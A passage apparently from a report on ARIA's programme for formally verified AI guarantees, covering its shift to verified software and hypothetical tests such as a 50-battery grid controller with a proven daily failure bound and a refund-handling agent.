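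These changes are weak evidence about the curse of dimensionality, because ARIA attributes them to the pace of AI progress rather than to failed attempts at verification. But they moved the work to an area that needs much less of a world model. In 2024 ARIA had left verified software out of the applications call, partly because it considered the approach already proven. ARIA noted in the call that the world model for such software is implicit in the logic of the specification. A proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden message can cover all possible inputs without predicting who sends them, which puts it close to Level 5. The proof doesn't limit what an AI system can do through the messages that the firewall allows.

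As the tools mature, Ammann still intends to extend them to energy, transport and medical devices. According to the new thesis, verifiers may have to check complex scientific models, such as those of the climate or an epidemic, for consistency rather than correctness. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

### A guarantee that someone would pay for

Progress would mean a non-trivial bound for a task that people would pay an AI to do. The cancelled round could have produced one for the power grid. Suppose an AI decides every half hour whether to charge or discharge each of 50 large batteries, and the grid operator's existing controller fails to keep enough power in reserve on one day in a thousand. To be useful, the AI would have to earn more than the existing controller and have a proven failure probability of at most 0.001 per day.

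The operator would define failure before the researchers chose a method, so that the researchers couldn't leave out variables that made verification harder. The model would include the charge levels of all 50 batteries, demand and the weather, which are too many variables for a single joint grid. The batteries could be similar enough for a compositional method, although they all affect the same reserve. The researchers could then repeat the test with 500 batteries to see whether the bound and the computing time remained acceptable.

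The bound would also have to cover events outside the model, such as a software fault that disconnects every battery at once. A day has 48 half-hour steps, so even if the model contributed no risk, such events could have a probability of at most about 0.00002 per step. By the 3/N rule, supporting that figure with data alone would take about 3,000 days (more than eight years) of records without such an event. A backup that works without the batteries would relax this requirement.

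An agent that handles customers' refund requests would be a harder test. If it can only approve, refuse or refer a request, a model of payments and fraud may be enough to bound the company's losses. If the agent can also write freely to customers, the model has to cover what they might do after reading its messages, or the specification has to exclude those effects. Researchers could measure how much the guarantee weakens as they add each new kind of output.
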